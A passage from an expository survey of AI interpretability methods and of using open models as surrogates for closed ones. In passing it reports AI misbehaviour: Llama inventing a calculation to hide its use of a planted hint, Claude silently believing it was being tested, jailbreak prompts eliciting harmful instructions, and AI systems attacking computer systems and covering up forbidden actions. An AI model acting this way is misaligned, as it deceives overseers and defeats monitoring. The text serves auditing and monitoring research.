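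They also measured the problem more generally, by making the same change to the small model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects on the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The gap grew over further layers, and the effects diverged much more in size than in direction. The graphs did better on a narrower test. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. A single edge is therefore a reasonable guide to nearby effects, but a long chain of edges needs to be tested separately.

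Autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features, as one would expect if "dog law" and "dog plus law" fit equally well. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues found that random baselines matched trained autoencoders on some measures, so a high score on one of those measures can't show that the trained autoencoder has learned anything about the model. Madsen and colleagues point out that a feature can help to rebuild an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object to the whole approach, arguing that interpretability researchers treat statistical artefacts as real things.

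Ameisen and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They hope to limit unfaithful solutions by training the transcoder on varied text and making it match the activations at every layer. The Dallas example shows that this isn't enough, and they accept that they still need to test each mechanism afterwards. A feature can also be useful without being the only possible one. If replacing the "Texas" feature with the "California" one reliably changes the capital Haiku names, the intervention shows something about Haiku, whichever set of features supplied the two directions. This argument supports particular findings, but not the idea that the graph lists the model's true parts.

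A more radical reply is to do without the second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The image classifier InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on its architecture and weak research tools. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The companion study on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that people can predict when they will be active.

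If this holds up, researchers could study the model's original parts without having to check whether a transcoder had substituted a different mechanism. They would still need to test the descriptions of the neurons. Both works come from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis.

### A decoder that answers questions

An attribution graph takes an expert hours to read. Another approach trains a language model to read the activations and report on them in words. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such a system at the research organisation Transluce to explain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It has two parts:

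- The encoder reads Llama's activations at one middle layer. It scores 32,768 concepts for each token and keeps the 16 with the highest scores.
- The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the surviving concepts and a question, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?", and writes a reply.

The encoder does not receive the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many different questions. The decoder gets information about the activations only through the list of selected concepts, which people can inspect. This is a concept bottleneck like Koh's, except that the concepts have no names until a separate program describes each one from the texts in which it is most active.

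Few examples exist of activations paired with correct explanations, so Huang and colleagues trained mostly on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two parts, the encoder reads Llama's activations on the middle one, and the decoder has to predict the last. Training minimises

−Σ log *p*(next token | earlier tokens of the last part, concepts from the middle part)

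The decoder doesn't receive the first two parts as text, so it does better when the concepts carry more information. After 72 million tokens of this training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as their jobs or whether they are married. They took the correct answers from Llama's behaviour, using only conversations in which it had answered several related questions consistently.

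The main training target is the real continuation of the passage, which may differ from what Llama would have predicted. Training therefore rewards the system for using anything in the activations that helps predict text, whether or not Llama uses it. Huang and colleagues also tried training on Llama's own predictions, which would be closer to explaining Llama, and got slightly worse results.

They tested the decoder on behaviour that Llama doesn't report accurately. In one test, they asked Llama for a very large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and put the answer in the prompt as a secret hint. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. But a version without the bottleneck did best, closely followed by LatentQA, an earlier method that never had one. With only 16 concepts, the decoder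 began to succeed only when trained the most.

Another test used three kinds of prompt that trick Llama into giving harmful instructions. On one kind, the decoder with 16 concepts correctly identified what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. On another, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the success rate, so the 16 concepts omitted information that was in Llama's activations. These rates are somewhat inflated for all the methods, because Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the question and used the best one for each method and kind of prompt.

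When a chosen concept, such as oceans, was added to Llama's activations, the decoder named it much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although the decoder had not been trained on altered activations. The encoder did less well here, finding fewer directly relevant concepts than an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same text. The readability of the encoder's concepts also improved little after about 100 million tokens, while that of an autoencoder with 50 active features kept improving and overtook it.

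### Checking what the decoder writes

People can check a surprising answer by looking at the concepts in the bottleneck. For example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what Llama was considering besides numbers, its answer mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. As dates, 9/11 does come after 9/9. Earlier research also linked the error to dates, finding that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrects it.

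In a second case, without such an intervention, Llama refused 50 harmful requests and usually gave the user's safety as its reason. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. They count this as independent support because the descriptions came from a different process.

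This is weak support because the same description also covers full stops, formal contexts, responsibility and references to future events, so the concept could be active on a wide range of texts. The concept's activity would be evidence about refusals only if it were lower on requests that Llama accepts. Even then, a request to build a bomb inevitably involves the law, and Llama could represent that fact without refusing because of it. Suppressing the concept and checking whether Llama still refuses would be a more direct test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design an experiment that shows why a refusal happened.

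The risk arises because a decoder that starts as a copy of a language model is already good at writing likely explanations. Given a few concepts about bombs and a question about motives, it can produce a sensible answer from general knowledge, and the answer would read the same whether or not it described Llama. Checking the concepts shows what information the decoder received, but another opaque network, with 8 billion parameters, turns those concepts into the answer.

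### Translating activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the design of a sparse autoencoder, but with written text instead of feature scores as the bottleneck. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies by rewarding them for making the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals.

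Researchers at Anthropic used these descriptions to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where Claude's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it hadn't said so, and other methods supported these findings. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that had been trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without access to the model's training data. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than anything in the Llama study, since an investigator starts without knowing what is wrong.

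Rebuilding the activations tests the description, since one with nothing true in it would be of little help, but it doesn't test every phrase. Suppose the activations contain "Texas" and the description reads "the user is planning a trip to Texas". The second copy can recover the Texas direction, so the invented trip may barely increase the reconstruction error. Training could also lead the two copies to use words with meanings that differ from the ones people give them. Anthropic summarises the project as training Claude to translate its thoughts into readable text. The paper is more cautious, noting that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, though they became more informative as training went on.

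The J-lens is a simpler tool that leaves less room for invention. It measures how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its activations, averages this over many positions in a text, and uses the result to list the words that a middle layer represents. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. In early tests, it more reliably found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas question. The output is only a list of words, so a person still has to work out how they are connected.

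### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, built from readable parts. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be practical.

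Developers also have more urgent reasons to read activations. They often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did these things, and its own account may be wrong, as Llama's was about the hint.

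Other teams have made similar choices. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems with measurable results. The older tools are still in use, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* includes a new type of sparse autoencoder.

The two new tasks need different evidence. A monitor only has to flag bad behaviour more often than good, and its developers can measure this by counting missed cases and false alarms. It could do well even if some of its descriptions were wrong. An investigation into why a model attacked a particular system needs a description that is faithful in that one case, which good average performance doesn't guarantee. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text readers in its products, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to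 be a primary line of defence.

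## Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Transcoders, sparse autoencoders and text readers all need a model's activations. Anthropic can read Claude's, but outside researchers can't get the internal states of any closed model, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Even outside evaluators often get only a model's outputs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that this access is at the developer's discretion. Developers restrict access partly for security, since activations could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests reducing that risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

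Many researchers therefore study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also hold for closed ones. This makes the open model an unusual surrogate. People can inspect it, but it is as hard to understand as any other deep network, and nobody fitted it to the closed model, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their sparse surrogate to match a dense model's activations. An explanation of the closed model obtained this way can be wrong because it misdescribes the open model or because the closed model works differently.

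### Measuring fidelity between two language models

Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta measured how far language models differ in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They start from log-odds, which they can calculate without seeing inside a model if its interface returns the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. For a prompt *x* that asks a true-or-false question,

ℓ(*x*) = log P(true | *x*) − log P(false | *x*)

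If the model considers only these two answers, a log-odds of 3 means that it gives "true" a probability of about 95%. To find out how much a sentence matters, Chlenski and colleagues delete it and calculate its attribution:

Δℓ = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without the sentence)

In this invented example, two models read a short passage and answer whether a bridge opened before 1900.

| Text | Log-odds, model A | Attribution, model A | Log-odds, model B | Attribution, model B |
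|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| Without "The mayor opened the bridge in 1894" | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Without "Trains were crossing it by 1896" | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Without "It is 300 metres long" | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Both models answer "true" with the same confidence, but A relies on the sentence about the mayor and B on the one about the trains. Anyone who used A to explain B would point to the wrong sentence.

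Chlenski and colleagues compare models over many prompts using r², the squared correlation, which measures how well a straight line predicts one model's values from the other's (1 is a perfect fit).

- **Prediction fidelity** is the r² between two models' log-odds.
- **Attribution fidelity** is the r² between their attributions, over every deleted piece of every prompt.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** is the r² between internal quantities, such as how much attention each piece receives. Only open models allow this measurement.
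- **Cross-prediction** is the r² between an internal quantity in an open model and another model's attributions.

Two of the internal quantities come from splitting the attribution itself. Let *z* be the model's final activations and *v* the direction that separates "true" from "false" in its output. When each answer is a single token, ℓ = *z* · *v*, so

Δℓ = ‖Δ*z*‖ · ‖*v*‖ · cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

Here ‖Δ*z*‖ is how far the deletion moves the activations, and the cosine is how closely that movement lines up with *v*. Suppose *v* has length 1, and deleting the sentence about the mayor moves both models' activations by 10. If the cosine is 0.25 in A and 0.02 in B, the same size of change gives attributions of 2.5 in A and 0.2 in B, as in the table.

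### Agreement on answers and on evidence

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families. They ran five open models themselves (four sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1-8B) and used six others through hosted interfaces. Three of those six were larger Llama models with public weights, so only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were closed. The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A program split the full prompts, including the instructions and the question, into 27,516 segments.

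| What is compared | Pairs of models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction fidelity) | All | 0.718 |
| Attributions (attribution fidelity) | All | 0.451 |
| Average attention to each segment | Open only | 0.904 |
| Size of the change in activations | Open only | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer | Open only | 0.201 |
| Average attention in one model, attributions in another | Open to any | 0.002 |

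Between an open model and a hosted one, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and attribution fidelity was 0.404. Random variation between runs explains little of the shortfall, since it would still allow a fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair. But part of the 0.451 arises because deleting the question moves every model away from its answer, which isn't agreement about evidence. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers, an r² of 0.175 remained. Passage sentences give a cleaner result, since their attribution fidelity fell from 0.404 to 0.017 after shuffling.

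Agreement was much lower for single words, at 0.168. Across BoolQ, ANLI, WinoGrande and RACE, prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. Rewriting the instructions instead of deleting text gave a similar result. On 400 ANLI questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the r² between their responses to rewritten instructions was below 0.1.

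Attention shows the largest contrast. Open models attend to much the same segments, but their attention barely predicts how deleting a segment will change the answer. Over all segments, r² is at most 0.005, however Chlenski and colleagues combine the attention weights. They call this an "access-validity inversion" because the signals that require access to a model's interior predicted its behaviour less well than deleting text from outside did.

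The figure is near zero partly because attention is never negative, while an attribution is negative when a sentence favours "false". Attention therefore can't show which answer a sentence supports. If the sign is ignored and only the size of the effect counts, average attention explains about 13% of the variation among passage sentences. The size of the change in activations explains 42.5%, so some internal signals do carry useful information.

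The result extends an older debate. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention often didn't correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of removing it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such results don't rule out every use of attention as an explanation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives them some support. Its method learns a weight for each attention head, and the weighted combination predicts the effect of removing text about as well as methods that need much more computation. Averaging all the heads may therefore discard information from some of them.

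*Pando* (2026) tested internal access on models whose own explanations were faithful, misleading or absent. When the explanations were faithful, questioning a model worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when a method isolated the features that decided the answer.

### Agreement on the right answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models are more alike in their answers than in the reasons for them. But prediction fidelity pools prompts with different correct answers, which raises it for any two models that are usually right. Suppose two models' scores both average +5 on prompts where the answer is "true" and −5 where it is "false", and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 2. Among prompts with the same correct answer, the two models' scores are then unrelated. Yet across all prompts, with equal numbers of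 each answer, r² is (25/29)² = 0.74, slightly higher than the actual 0.718.

Attributions don't get the same boost, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels the +5 or −5. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each correct answer.

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
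| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly disappears within one answer and reverses when both models are right. The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only correct answers removes every log-odds value on one side of zero, and narrowing a quantity's range usually lowers its correlations. The table shows that the original gap came largely from agreement on the right answer, but it doesn't establish that models agree more on evidence than on confidence. Attribution fidelity stays between about 0.43 and 0.56 throughout, so a surrogate leaves roughly half of the variation in another model's attributions unexplained.

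Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. It ranked the 55 pairs in almost the same order as attribution fidelity did, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Which answers a surrogate can explain

Average agreement between two models hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues studied how well Qwen 2.5-14B could explain GPT-4o, and sorted the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Also in the top third, picking a sentence at random would find the one that mattered most to GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would find it 63% of the time, so some of the agreement can be achieved without a language model. Sorting by Qwen's confidence didn't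 help, because a model can be confident without relying on any one sentence.

This works mainly for "true" answers, because a passage often states the supporting fact in one place. A "false" answer can depend on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting sentences can't reveal.

The surrogate is also least reliable on the hosted model's mistakes, which an investigator may most want to explain. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared a top sentence in only 40% to 49% of cases, even within Qwen's top third. When Qwen made the same mistake, they shared one in 66% to 80% of cases. Shared mistakes are fairly common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that almost all pairs of models, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, especially if they share a developer or architecture.

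An investigator can at least discard prompts on which the two models disagree. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, used this check in a cheaper version of LIME and Kernel SHAP. Explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers directly takes about 50,000 queries and costs over $100, so they ran the altered prompts these methods need through small open models instead. They first tested each small model on a sample, and used its explanations only where it gave the same answer as GPT-4o. These explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of those computed from GPT-4o itself.

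This measures something different from the r² of 0.451, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues count how often an explanation's simple model predicts GPT-4o's answer on altered prompts, and two explanations can predict equally well while ranking the words differently. A practical test gives more direct support: they used explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts without losing more than a tenth of its performance. The small models' explanations allowed about 92% as much deletion as GPT-4o's own.

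*AttriBoT* (2024) also found high correlations between the attributions of small and large models from the same family. In its method, the small model scores the large model's response instead of choosing its own, which removes one source of disagreement. In Chlenski's BoolQ test, where each model scored its own "true" and "false", being from the same family raised attribution fidelity only from 0.439 to 0.489.

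Chlenski's results cover classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice, but not essays, programs or answers that follow a long chain of written reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none comes from Anthropic. The main intervention was deleting text, which risks creating unnatural inputs, as in LIME. The hosted interfaces returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the other could be missing. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, about a quarter of the segments dropped out for such reasons.

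### Do findings about a model's interior transfer?

Chlenski and colleagues didn't test the directions and circuits that interpretability researchers usually look for. The best way to check these in a closed model starts with its developer's findings. In 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotions as directions in its activations. The directions differ mainly along two axes, which correlate with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Two groups then looked for the same axes in open models.

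| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The Gemma 2 result comes from Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, who fixed the layer in advance. The last two rows come from van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, and are biased upward because they are the best values over many layers and two sets of stories. Valence still clearly recurs, but arousal is less certain. In the models van der Ben and colleagues tested, arousal depended heavily on which stories they used, and Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because it appeared only in late layers and with the full list of emotions.

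The valence axis also appears at different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is strongest before the halfway point and then fades, while in Apertus-8B it emerges only in the second half. Its depth in one model may therefore be a poor guide to its depth in another. Part of the pattern may come from the words themselves, since Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. Neither group tested Anthropic's causal claim that changing these directions changes what the model does.

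Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested causal effects in 11 open models. They used a linear map to translate the direction that makes one model refuse requests into a second model's activations. They then added the translated direction while the second model answered harmless questions. A map fitted to ordinary questions reproduced 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised this to 102%. Random directions achieved at most 1%, and a map fitted only to school maths achieved 2%. So the direction transfers almost completely, but only if the map's training data includes text where refusal is relevant.

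Fitting the map requires the second model's activations, so outsiders can't use it to study a closed model. Anyone who has those activations can also find the refusal direction directly from the same 32 prompts. The experiment is still good evidence that open models share a mechanism for refusal.

Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a direction that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, recovering 88% and 98% of its benefit on two benchmarks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that models barely use such information. Erasing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The two results are compatible because models can share a direction without relying on it, and Armstrong's group used the direction only to score answers, never to change what a model did.

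Usama and Chang also compared activations between 14 models, before and after the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should transfer, while findings about later reasoning probably won't. But high similarity on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that models have learned the same thing, because in a separate comparison untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612.

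Circuits may be harder to transfer than directions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in small models trained from different random starting points. The heads developed in similar ways, but their positions were less consistent. Even within one model, circuits can differ between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of such variants. Each variant's circuit also explained the other variant in only 43 pairs, and neither circuit did so in seven.

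Most circuit research uses models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, according to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). Outsiders can't inspect a large closed model for those circuits, but they can test whether it makes the mistakes a circuit would cause, such as the one Gao's bracket-counting circuit makes on long lists. A match would be only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same error.
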